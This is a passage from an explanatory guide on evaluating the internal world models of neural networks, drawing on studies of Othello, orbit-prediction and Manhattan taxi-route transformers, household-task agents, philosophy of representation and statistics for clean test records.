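An evaluator needs both scores. A network that labels every sequence 1 is perfectly consistent for sequences that share a state, but it can't tell different states apart. Random labeling separates different states well, but it also gives different labels to sequences that share a state. In the published scores, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

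For continuous quantities, such as a planet's position, the test measures how well the network's answer for one input predicts its answer for another. It then compares the results with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, a plot of the network's results against the oracle's follows the 45-degree line.

Vafa and colleagues tested five kinds of network on the five-position line and on Othello. All five made legal moves every time on the line and about 90% of the time in Othello. On the line, a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, scored 0.483 for respecting state and 0.677 for distinguishing it. An LSTM, an older design, scored 0.782 and 0.921.

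On Othello, the trained transformer scored about the same as an untrained one for respecting state (0.703 against 0.708) and lower for distinguishing state (0.624 against 0.843). Training on millions of games had made it more likely to treat different boards alike. Further tests showed that the networks tended to treat boards as the same when they had the same legal next moves. When the researchers trained a network to reproduce the board, it often got some tiles wrong, but the wrong board frequently allowed the same moves as the real one. This is what one would expect if training corrects only errors that worsen the outputs, since these networks had been trained only to predict moves.

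A network's score on the inductive bias probe seems to matter for new tasks. Networks that scored higher also did better when the researchers retrained them to answer other questions about the board, such as which colour had more tiles.

The method has two limits. First, the evaluator has to supply the world model to test against, so a low score shows that the network doesn't extrapolate by that model but doesn't show what it does instead. Second, the method tests how a network learns, whereas the group's earlier study of Manhattan taxi routes tested a fixed network's outputs. A low score is therefore more worrying if the system's owners intend to adapt it to new tasks than if they will never retrain it.

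### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

In the paper's main experiment, Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network that could predict planets' orbits had also learned something like Newton's law of gravitation. In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant.

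The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one sun and up to ten planets, and wrote each one as a sequence of positions at intervals of either a week or six months. The training set contained 20 billion tokens, the units in which the network receives its data. The researchers divided the range of each coordinate, from −50 to 50 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins, each about two million kilometres wide. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. Its predictions reached an R² above 0.9999 on solar systems that were not in its training data.

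The inductive bias probe gave very different results. Under Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets from simple functions of this state and trained a copy of the network on each. The copies gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in very similar states.

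They then trained the network further to predict the force directly, using the orbits of our own solar system. They gave it the true force vector at 1% of the points and had it predict the rest. The predictions were poor. An oracle that received the true state and averaged the two most similar labelled cases did well with the same amount of data, so the task was feasible.

Finally, they trained the network to predict the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. They did this for five separate samples of solar systems, which they called galaxies.

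| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

In three of the five formulas, the force doesn't depend on distance. Symbolic regression recovered the correct law from the oracle's predictions every time. Symbolic regression returns some formula for any set of numbers, so getting cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) doesn't show that the network computes it anywhere. But getting a different strange formula for each sample suggests that no single simple law lies behind the network's predictions.

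A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the network could not have worked out that mass, or the force, from the path alone. This could make the test unfair, but the researchers largely addressed the problem. They included two labelled points from each symbolic regression test system in the training data, which gives information about the masses. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose motion does reveal those masses. The results were nearly the same, and symbolic regression found a force proportional to m₁/exp(r), which is still not Newton's law.

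### Ellipses or forces, depending on the design

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure to particular design choices rather than to a general inability of transformers to learn physics.

Liu and colleagues first examine how the network represents the coordinate bins. Before training, a transformer has no information that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001, because each bin gets its own random list of numbers. It has to learn which bins are neighbours. Liu and colleagues took the trained network that Vafa's group had released and used a linear probe to read the coordinates off these lists, with an R² of about 0.86. The probe recovered the rough layout, but a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. They argue that a network without a good map can't calculate distances reliably, let alone a force that depends on distance. This may overstate the damage,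 since the same network predicted positions almost perfectly and, as they acknowledge, could store a better map in a form that a linear probe misses.

In smaller experiments, using fewer bins gave a much better map. Another remedy is to drop the bins and give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked less well. Liu and colleagues traced the problem to small errors that build up when the network predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies off. Adding random noise to the past positions during training largely fixed this, and the network then predicted better than the best version with bins.

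It still didn't learn forces. For that, the researchers had to limit how many past positions the network could use. If a planet is at r(t) now and was at r(t − Δt) one short step ago, its next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a × Δt²,

where a is the acceleration caused by gravity. The first two terms just continue the motion in a straight line. A network that receives only two positions therefore has to get the acceleration from somewhere, and the obvious way is to calculate it from the planet's distance to the sun. A network that receives a hundred positions can fit an ellipse through them and extend it.

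The probe results matched this prediction. With two positions, the force could be read from the internal activity with an R² of about 0.999, compared with about 0.9 with a hundred. The measurements of the ellipse could be read with an R² of about 0.9 with two positions and about 0.998 with a hundred. The ellipse-fitting network also predicted future positions more accurately, because it was less sensitive to noise. It is therefore the better network for someone who only wants to know where a planet will be, even though it doesn't use Newton's law.

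It is therefore debatable whether the ellipse-fitting network is wrong. The orbits in these simulations really are ellipses, so leaving out the force makes the network's model incomplete but not necessarily false. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism would do better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not show this.

The two studies are also less comparable than they look. Vafa's test requires a network to apply the force to a new task, whereas Liu and colleagues used linear probes, which show only that the force can be read from their network. Their simulated sun also always had the same mass, which makes the force much easier to work out. Still, their results make it hard to treat the original failure as a general fact about transformers. An evaluator who finds a fault like this should ask the developers how they encoded the data and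 how much history the network receives.

What a network is trained to predict also matters. In *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, Detkov and Thomson (2026) built artificial worlds that follow a known rule, for example that "right" undoes "left", so if going left from place 2 leads to place 1, going right from place 1 leads to place 2. They trained networks on 95% of the moves in a world of 1,024 places and tested them on the remaining 5%, all of which could be worked out from the training moves and the rule.

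Networks trained in the usual way, on paths that showed every intermediate place, learned the training moves but did no better than chance on other moves, except in a trivial world where two actions were identical. In 64% of their mistakes, the networks answered as if two different actions did the same thing, although nearly all the training data contradicted this. When Detkov and Thomson hid the intermediate places, so that the networks had to combine moves internally, average accuracy rose to 96% for three of the four kinds of rule. Neither method taught the networks that repeating an action several times can lead back to the start.

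The same change helped in a simulated 3D environment, where a network predicted what an agent would see after each step. Accuracy rose from 51% to 93% on whether forward-then-right leads to the same view as right-then-forward. This kind of test is useful when an evaluator knows a rule that the subject obeys, because the pattern of mistakes can show what the network has instead.

### What makes an internal state wrong

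All of these methods compare an internal state of the network with something in the world. But an internal state can be wrong about a wall only if it represents the wall, and philosophers disagree on whether a network's internal states represent anything.

In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Duede (2023) separates two meanings of "representation" that he thinks people confuse. In AI research and neuroscience, a representation is often just a pattern of activity that helps produce behaviour. In the philosophy of science, a model represents something if features of the model correspond to features of that thing. Networks obviously have representations in the first sense. Their inputs and outputs also correspond to things in the world, such as someone's height and weight. But Duede finds no good reason to believe that the units in between correspond to particular features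 of the subject, and he concludes that networks represent their subjects only as highly idealised models do.

Duede's best example is a network that predicts a property of chemical compounds. Its developers saw that the first layer grouped the elements much as the periodic table does, and that later layers seemed to deal with interactions between elements. They concluded that the network had learned essential knowledge of chemistry. Duede replies that they assumed what they needed to show, that the layers contain concepts. This criticism is fair when researchers only look at patterns, but weaker when they change a pattern and correctly predict what the network will do next.

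Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, also compares networks to idealised models but draws a more optimistic conclusion. Thomas Schelling's model of segregation moves counters around a board according to one simple preference about neighbours. It looks nothing like a city, but people can still learn something from it about how segregation might arise. Sullivan favours the view that a model represents its subject if there is a key that translates facts about the model into true claims about the subject. For example, a viewer who knows that the colours in a photograph are inverted can draw the same conclusions about the person in it as they could from the original. Sullivan accepts that nobody may know the key for a particular network.

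Kieval, in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, answers that scientists don't use networks like this. They reason about the parts of Schelling's model, but with a standard network they read off the answer and believe it. Kieval thinks that a network counts as a scientific representation only if its builders have designed knowledge of the subject into it. His example is AlphaFold2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Its design pushes its distance estimates to obey the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two together. Such constraints give scientists some reason to trust what the network learns, even though they can't read the details.

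Kieval also argues that probes and interventions explain the network, not what it models. This is a problem for a biologist who hopes to learn about proteins by studying AlphaFold2's internals, but hardly one for an evaluator, who wants to understand the network and already has other information about what it models.

The philosopher Rosa Cao offers a more practical answer. *What are representations for?* (Cao, 2022) distinguishes at least four notions of representation, from conscious thoughts to patterns of brain activity that vary with some quantity. Cao has argued that something is a representation if we can pick it out repeatedly and manipulate it to do what a representation should do in that context. We can use probes to pick something out and interventions to manipulate it. On this view, the vacuum cleaner's network is wrong about the wall if a pattern of activity reliably varies with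 the wall's distance, changing the pattern changes the steering accordingly, and the pattern indicates the wrong distance.

This account seems the most useful for an evaluator, but it makes what counts as an error depend on the description the evaluator starts with. The Othello network's internal state, for example, is often wrong as a picture of the whole board but usually right as a record of which moves are legal. Different methods may also pick out different patterns. Mace argues in *Vehicle Indeterminacy in Memory Neuroscience* that checking results across methods, which normally settles such questions in science, fails when neuroscientists try to say which patterns in the brain carry a memory. Mace takes this as a reason to be pragmatic about representations. For an evaluator, it is also a reason to try a second probe before reporting a fault.

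### The evaluator's account is also a model

An evaluator who says that a network represents a wall half a metre from its true position is using a simplified model of the network. A linear probe, for instance, assumes that the network encodes distance along a single direction in its activity. Sullivan argues that interpretability methods are themselves idealised models, which can fail like any others. Like a climate model or a metro map, the evaluator's account of the network is incomplete but may still be good enough for its purpose.

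Researchers disagree about how to judge such accounts. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers take networks apart into pieces that people can understand, to learn how the networks produce their outputs. In this tradition, a good account is faithful to the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that how well an explanation fits a network is a well-defined question, and that explanations should be falsifiable.

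In December 2025, Nanda (2025) wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that his team at Google DeepMind, one of the field's leading groups, had moved away from "ambitious reverse-engineering". The team now picks problems it considers important for making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are tests on today's models that stand in for those problems. He also recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only when these fail. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he used the Claude Sonnet experiment as an example, because a simple change to the model's activity had worked better than more complex methods. Nanda was already pessimistic about the older goal. The introduction to an interview by Wiblin reports that he saw no path to understanding deeply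 and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

The post *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* defends the goal of fully understanding how networks work. It argues that claims that the programme is dead are exaggerated, since researchers keep finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of parts of networks. Its main argument is that understanding a mechanism makes it much easier to work out what is really going on. A reply to the post objects that people can't fully understand AI systems, because these systems absorb much of the world's detail, which is more than any person can hold in mind.

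Critics of the pragmatic approach have focused on how it measures success. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, yogesh accepts the approach's appeal but calls it "quietly broken" to keep the tools of interpretability while judging them by a chosen downstream metric. A commenter on Nanda's post argued that hardly anyone could have predicted the uses of the most important breakthroughs, citing Newton and Darwin as examples. Researchers may also get better at the proxy task without getting better at the real problem. Nanda's team recognises this risk and advises researchers to keep looking for ways their own proxies fail.

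The pragmatic standard seems largely right for deciding whether to approve a particular system. The evaluator needs to predict where the system will fail in its intended use, but doesn't need to understand the whole network. The evaluator can test an account of the system's errors by writing down the failures it predicts before checking for them. If the robot misjudges one corner, according to the account, it should turn too early there and nowhere else. The case for deeper understanding is stronger when nobody knows which failures to look for, because a proxy task only rewards finding faults that someone thought to include.

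## Working out which internal errors affect the task

An evaluator who finds an error in a network's internal model doesn't yet know whether it affects the task. The half-metre error in the vacuum cleaner's model of one corner might leave a strip of floor dirty every day, or it might never change where the cleaner turns. Box's product of discrepancy and transmission still applies, but a network has no short formula that gives the transmission, so the evaluator has to measure it.

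### Following an error to its cost

The most direct test is to repair the fault with an intervention and compare the robot's path with and without the repair. If the path never changes, the error isn't affecting the robot in the cases tried. Deleting the reading is a less useful test, because it can show that the network uses the reading without showing that the error does harm.

A fault that changes the output often does so only in some cases. Suppose the robot turns too early when it approaches the corner from the left, but not from the right, where it steers by a different wall. The evaluator then needs to know how often the robot comes from the left in ordinary use, which may differ a lot from the test runs. A later layer of the network, a second pass over the floor or a person who checks the result may also correct the mistake. The error affects the user only if none of these corrects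 it.

A rough estimate combines these steps. Let p_k be the share of uses that are of kind k, s_k the chance that the error spoils the result in such a case and nothing corrects it, and c_k the cost when that happens. Adding up over all kinds of case gives

expected cost per use = Σ p_k × s_k × c_k.

Suppose a cleaning robot misses a strip of floor whenever it approaches from the left, which happens on 10% of runs. If a second pass covers the strip four times out of five, the strip stays dirty on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of runs. An owner who needs a minute to sweep it loses about a second per run on average. The same 2% failure rate could be unacceptable for a robot that disinfects operating theatres.

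### Errors that cancel and errors that something corrects

The estimate treats each fault separately, so it is wrong when two faults compensate for each other. Suppose the network places the wall half a metre too near but also starts each turn half a metre too late. The robot still turns in the right place. An evaluator who repairs only the distance will make the robot hit the wall, and may wrongly conclude that the original reading was correct. Repairing both faults leaves the path unchanged, which shows that they cancel out. The evaluator can then look for conditions that would change one error but not the other. For example, if the delay grows with speed, the robot will hit the wall in its fast mode.

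Large networks can look as if they correct themselves. When researchers ablate (remove) part of a language model, later parts often seem to compensate, an effect that *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) describes under the name self-repair. It would be reassuring if the same mechanism also caught the network's ordinary mistakes. But Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of the apparent repair was there before anyone removed anything. On their account, some later units act as a counterweight to the earlier part. Removing that part also removes the signal they were pushing against, so the output changes less than expected. They describe the response of a unit r by a straight line,

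E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r × λ,

where λ is the strength of the signal, γ_r is how strongly the unit responds to it, and own_r is the part of the response that doesn't depend on it. The line fitted 68 of the 81 directions they examined in four language models, all on one kind of factual task. If they are right, a small change after an ablation is poor evidence that the network would catch a natural error. It is safer to vary the strength of the signal than to compare only "present" with "absent".

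Language models recover from some corrupted inputs. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) found that this recovery builds up gradually over the layers. In a small model, disabling all eight attention heads in a layer (the parts that move information between positions in the text) left accuracy close to normal on average. An evaluator therefore may not find a single component that makes the corrections. It is probably easier to feed the system realistic mistakes and count how many reach the output.

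People can also correct a system's output without retraining it. If the vacuum cleaner's readings are always half a metre short, adding half a metre fixes them. A constant correction works badly when the error varies. Suppose the readings are half a metre short in a fifth of places and exact everywhere else, so that they are 0.1 metres short on average. Adding 0.1 metres everywhere brings the average error to zero, but it leaves the bad readings 0.4 metres short and makes the good ones 0.1 metres too long. The average size of the error, ignoring its direction, rises from 0.10 to 0.16 metres. Correcting each place separately would work better, but it requires enough data from each place to estimate the error there.

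### The Manhattan taxi study

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), some of whom later ran the orbital study, gave an early demonstration in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model can score well on its task despite large internal errors. They generated routes from the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and a street map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route was written as an origin, a destination, a list of directions such as "north" or "south-west", and an end marker. They then trained transformers to predict the next item in a route, without giving the models the map.

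They made three training sets. The first had 2.9 million shortest paths. The second had 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, for which they varied the street lengths to imitate traffic. The third had 91 million random walks through the city. On pairs of origins and destinations not in the training data, between 96% and 99% of the networks' routes were valid. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path 97% of the time.

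The networks also passed the usual check, that the turn they rank highest is legal. Vafa and colleagues use a version of Connect-4 to explain why this check is weak. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks one at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are hardly ever full.

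A network can predict the next step well without tracking the state of the world, though it may track it anyway. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained small transformers on random walks across a grid. In one version, obstacles gave three different positions the same possible next moves. Predicting the next step therefore didn't require position, but the researchers could still read position from the networks' activity.

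Vafa and colleagues addressed this weakness with two tests that use sequences of moves. Both build on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages, which implies that for any two different states, some sequence of moves is legal from one and not from the other. The sequence may be long, so a test of single moves can miss the difference.

The compression test compares two different routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, so any continuation that is legal after one should be legal after the other. The researchers sampled 30 continuations from the network after the first route and checked whether the network gave every step a probability above 1% after the second. The pair failed if any step did not meet that threshold.

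The distinction test uses routes that lead to different states. Let D be the set of continuations that are legal after the first route but not the second, and B the shortest sequences that reveal the difference. Let D̂ and B̂ be the corresponding sets according to the network. Then

recall = |B ∩ D̂| / |B| and precision = |B̂ ∩ D| / |B̂|.

Recall is the share of real differences that the network respects, and precision is the share of the network's differences that are real.

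| Training routes | Top-ranked turn legal | Probe finds current intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

All three networks have excellent scores in the first two columns. The networks trained on shortest paths do badly in the other columns, while the random-walk network tells different states apart almost perfectly but fails half of the compression tests. Its compression score was 100% when the researchers looked only one step ahead.

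The researchers also tried to draw the map implied by each network's routes. An algorithm started with Manhattan's intersections, used real streets wherever it could, and added a false street only when a route required one. The random-walk network's map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers across other streets. As a check, the researchers took correct routes and changed turns at random, as often as the network made errors. The map from these routes was much closer to the real one, so they concluded that the network didn't just have the right map and make occasional random errors.

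### What the detours cost

These errors would not matter to a passenger whose taxi still took the shortest route. The researchers therefore changed the task slightly by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one and letting the network continue. The table shows the share of routes that were still valid.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% chance per turn | 10% | 50% | 75% |
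|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A 1% chance of a detour at each turn made nearly a third of the shortest-path network's routes fail. The random-walk network had a poor compression score, but its success rate hardly fell until at least half its turns were replaced. Replacing 75% of its turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest, rather than a random legal one, lowered its success rate further, to 51%.

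The 69% figure has a standard error of five percentage points, but a second experiment gave nearly the same result. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) reports repeating the 1% test with 1,000 routes on a new network trained on the shortest paths. The share of valid routes fell from 99.3% to 69.2%. The study was testing training methods meant to produce more consistent internal models, and the best of these reached only 73.3%.

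These averages mix routes that met a detour with routes that didn't. A rough calculation, which neither study reports, separates them. The shortest-path training set contains 120 million tokens for 2.9 million routes, or about 41 per route. Three of these are the origin, the destination and the end marker, which leaves about 38 turns. The share of routes with at least one detour is then

1 − 0.99³⁸ ≈ 0.32.

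The other 68% should succeed about 99% of the time, which accounts for nearly all the valid routes, so only about 4% of the routes with a detour can have succeeded. This estimate is very uncertain (counting all 41 tokens as turns would give about 10%), but it seems clear that the network nearly always fails after a detour.

Now suppose that a taxi fleet uses this network and road closures force a detour on one trip in 50. By the same arithmetic, its success rate would be

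0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.04 ≈ 0.97.

With a detour on one trip in ten, the success rate would be about 0.90. The internal model is equally bad in both cases, but one fleet would be barely affected and the other would fail one passenger in ten. A fleet might avoid most of the failures by requesting a new route from wherever the taxi ends up, since the network is good at fresh routes. That correction would come from outside the network and would need to be tested.

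Othello networks show the same contrast between kinds of training data. Vafa and colleagues tested two existing networks, one trained on championship games and the other on synthetic games. Both made legal moves when left to play without interference, but the championship network scored 0.00 for compression and the synthetic one 0.98. When each move had a 1% chance of being replaced with a random legal one, the championship network completed 66% of games legally and the synthetic one 99%. At 10%, the figures were 5% and 97%. Good players avoid most of the positions that random moves produce, so their games contain few examples of those positions for a network to learn from.

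### Wrong turns from an accurate map

The detours show that something is wrong inside the networks, but they don't show what it is. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's internal activity and concluded that its map of Manhattan is highly accurate. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from this activity at least nine times out of ten. Probes also identified where each legal turn leads, with 89% accuracy at intersections they had not been trained on.

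The network uses this map. In one experiment, the researchers let the taxi reach an intersection next to its destination, then changed the network's activity to represent another intersection, where a different turn led to the destination. The network chose the right turn for the new intersection in 93% of 200 trials. It never chose that turn without the change, and chose it only 8% of the time when they made the activity represent a random intersection instead.

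According to Beckmann and colleagues, the errors occur because the network loses track of the taxi's position. The network stores thousands of intersections in a small part of its activity, so their signals overlap. When the taxi has made 60 or more moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination, the signal for its true position becomes weak, and the signal for a different intersection can override it. Such situations made up 0.1% of the states in ordinary routes but 5.4% in the test used to reconstruct the map. Routes in that test started a median of 32 moves from the destination, compared with 9 in training.

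Most of these slips are harmless. Intersections that allow the same turns have similar representations, so a turn that is legal at the mistaken intersection is usually legal at the real one. The network also carries information about its recent positions, which helps it recover. Even so, 8.5% of the routes in this test contained an illegal turn. When the researchers kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, that share fell to 2.7%. Success on a severe version of the detour test, which could force three quarters of the turns, rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

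They also reinterpret the compression score. In all 146 pairs of routes they checked, the network's activity showed the correct intersection after both routes, including in the 94 pairs that failed. The continuations failed because they led into long, unusual routes on which the network later stopped tracking its location correctly. This probably also explains the strange reconstructed map. The earlier check changed turns at random, but a network that has stopped tracking its location makes errors that depend on where it is and how far it has gone.

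In the shortest-path network, Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, and the network's activity gave the correct set of legal turns for only 18.1%. The original probe had been right in 91% of examples, so how bad the map looks depends on the measure. But the detour results also suggest that this network's map is poor. An owner might help the random-walk network by supplying the taxi's position from satellite navigation, but the shortest-path network would probably need different training data.

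A more accurate map also doesn't guarantee better navigation. A smaller network trained on random walks had about as good a map as the larger network, but it succeeded on 77.5% of the severe detour tests, compared with the larger network's 63.1%, and lost track of its position about a third as often. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of world models for robots and similar systems, therefore recommends measuring a map's accuracy separately from its usefulness for navigation.

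### When worse predictions hardly matter

Developers often train AI agents to predict what will happen after each action, in the hope that better predictions will lead to better actions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the predictions are what improves the actions. The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a language model with about 7 billion parameters, and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in the bin.

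The experiment compared four conditions. The first was the original model without extra training. In the second, the model was rewarded when its prediction closely matched what the simulation returned. The third, the mismatched condition, used the same procedure but scored each prediction against an observation from some other moment, so the model learned the wrong consequences for its actions. In the fourth, a coin flip decided the reward.

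The researchers then measured pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt completes a task, and pass@64, the share of tasks that the agent completes at least once in 64 attempts. For prediction accuracy, another language model judged 1,200 predictions about situations that were not in the training data. These are the results when the agent received a list of permitted actions:

| Training | Prediction accuracy | pass@1 | pass@64 |
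|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

The agents trained on mismatched observations predicted their environment much worse than the untrained model did, but they kept about 89% of the gain in pass@1. True observations helped a little on single attempts. Without the list of permitted actions, this advantage disappeared. Pass@1 was then 9.0% after training on true observations, 14.5% after training on mismatched ones and 14.3% after training on coin flips.

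Training seems to have improved the agents in ways that had little to do with predicting correctly. They more often compared several actions before choosing, and the share of steps in which they repeated themselves fell from about 25% to 2–3%. In one task, an agent trained on mismatched observations wrote that the microwave wouldn't heat the apple and considered the stove, but it tried the microwave anyway and it worked.

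This fits the first step in tracing an error, checking whether the system uses the faulty part. The instructions for acting never asked the agents to predict anything, so their bad predictions may have had little effect on their actions. But the scoring did affect performance. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the model's answers, pass@1 fell from 37.3% to 28.4% for true observations and from 34.6% to 31.7% for mismatched ones. Shuffling also raised the mismatched agents' prediction accuracy to 49.6%, so better predictions again went with worse performance.

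The evidence is limited. The model is small by current standards, and larger models may use their predictions more. The researchers found a similar pattern in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of science experiments, but pass@1 was below 2% in every condition there, which leaves little to compare. They also tried a task with images of websites, but only with coin-flip rewards, so that test can't show the effect of wrong predictions.

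Agents may also ignore a world model they can call as a separate tool, in which case making it more accurate would help them little. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) found that models rarely chose to call one, and that most did worse on average at agent tasks when they had access to it. The GPT-5 family was the exception.

The taxi and household studies together show that an evaluator can't infer a system's accuracy from its success, or the reverse. The shortest-path network planned nearly perfect routes with a poor map, and Che and colleagues made their agents' predictions much worse with little loss of performance. The random-walk network had a good map but still took illegal turns.

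In other work, accuracy and success do tend to go together. *Dyna-Think* (2025) found a correlation of at least 0.32 between how well agents predicted their environment during a task and whether they completed it. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. Che and colleagues also cite an experiment with Rubik's cubes in which networks that represented the cube more accurately gained more from later training.

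*General agents contain world models* (2025) gives the strongest counterargument. It proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, its behaviour must contain an accurate model of how its environment changes. The longer the sequences of goals it can complete, the more accurate that model has to be. The theorem does not apply to the shortest-path network, which was good only at undisturbed routes and failed when the researchers asked for anything else. An evaluator can therefore infer something about a system's internal accuracy from its success across many long and varied tasks, but very little from success at one narrow task.

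## Testing the system in use and judging how far the results carry over

Tracing an internal error shows where a system might fail, but the evaluator has to run the system to find out how often it does. A direct test runs it on a sample of the uses it is being judged for. For the discharge-letter system, the evaluator would pick letters at random from those arriving at the practice, run the system on them in the usual way and have clinicians grade the summaries. An indirect test uses other cases, such as letters from a hospital in another region, and the evaluator then has to argue that the results apply to the intended uses.

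Sometimes only an indirect test is possible. The Rhine delta study examined what each water policy would do under several climate scenarios, at most one of which will happen. It tested its model by checking whether the model was right about past water levels in important lakes, and whether changing the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by a plausible amount. The operator of a nuclear plant can't wait for a leak to find out whether a model correctly predicts how radioactive material would spread.

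Using a system can also change the cases it is applied to. *Reliability in Machine Learning*, by Grote, Genin and Sullivan, calls this performativity. If a government imposes a lockdown because of an epidemic forecast, the epidemic may no longer resemble those used to test the model.

The strength of an indirect test depends on how the test cases differ from the intended ones. If the plant stands in a steep valley and its operator tests the model on smoke drifting over flat ground, a good result is weak evidence. The evaluator should therefore list the differences and give a reason for thinking each one doesn't matter.

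The same test can be direct for one hypothesis and indirect for another. If the practice runs the summariser for a month without showing GPs the summaries, it directly tests whether the summaries are correct. Whether GPs who read them would make the right changes to prescriptions still has to be inferred from the results.

### What a clean record supports

Suppose a system fails on a share p of uses and the evaluator draws n uses at random. If the uses are independent, the chance of seeing no failures at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, the evaluator needs so many trials that a system failing at exactly that rate would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

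0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ 2,995.

After n trials without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 trials if none fail, about 4,700 if one fails, and about 6,300 if two fail.

The example standard for discharge letters, 98 correct in every 100, is much easier to check, because 149 correct summaries in a row are enough for 95% confidence. But a test this short allows no failures, so it rejects many good systems. A system that fails on only one letter in 200 would pass it 47% of the time. With 500 letters, the evaluator can allow up to four failures at the same confidence level, and the same system would pass 89% of the time.

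The 95% describes the procedure, not the particular sample. Grote and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only before anyone draws the sample. The evaluator may still happen to draw an unusually easy set of letters.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for using a system's average test error to estimate its error on new cases. The test data must be independent of the system, the cases must be independent draws from one unchanging population, and there must be enough of them.

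Developers break the first condition when they use the test to choose a system. Suppose they build 20 versions, each of which fails on 2% of letters, and try each version on 100 letters. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least one version has no failures in the test is about 94%. That version is no better than the others, so the developers need to test it again on letters they didn't use to choose it.

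The second condition is easy to break without noticing. Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, trained a network to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They cut thousands of small patches from ten tissue slides from a Dutch hospital and kept two slides for testing. Patches from one slide come from the same patient and the same batch of stain, so the number of independent test cases is probably closer to the number of slides than to the number of patches.

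The study also tested the network on 34,904 patches from a second hospital, which prepares and stains its slides differently. It measured performance by AUC, the chance that the network gives a randomly chosen cancerous patch a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Averaged over five training runs, the AUC was 0.98 at the first hospital and 0.94 at the second. Pizzochero and Ratti reasonably say that the network generalises well. But the share of pairs it ranked wrongly rose from about 2% to about 6%, which might matter to the second hospital.

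Philosophers distinguish predicting a fact from accommodating it, which means building a theory to fit it. Pizzochero and Ratti's main argument is that most of the network's correct answers on new slides are largely accommodation, even though it never saw those slides, because training selected it for the patterns they share with the training slides. This means that thousands of successes on near-copies of the training data give an evaluator little more reason to trust a system on unfamiliar data.

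### Systems that pass the same test and then differ

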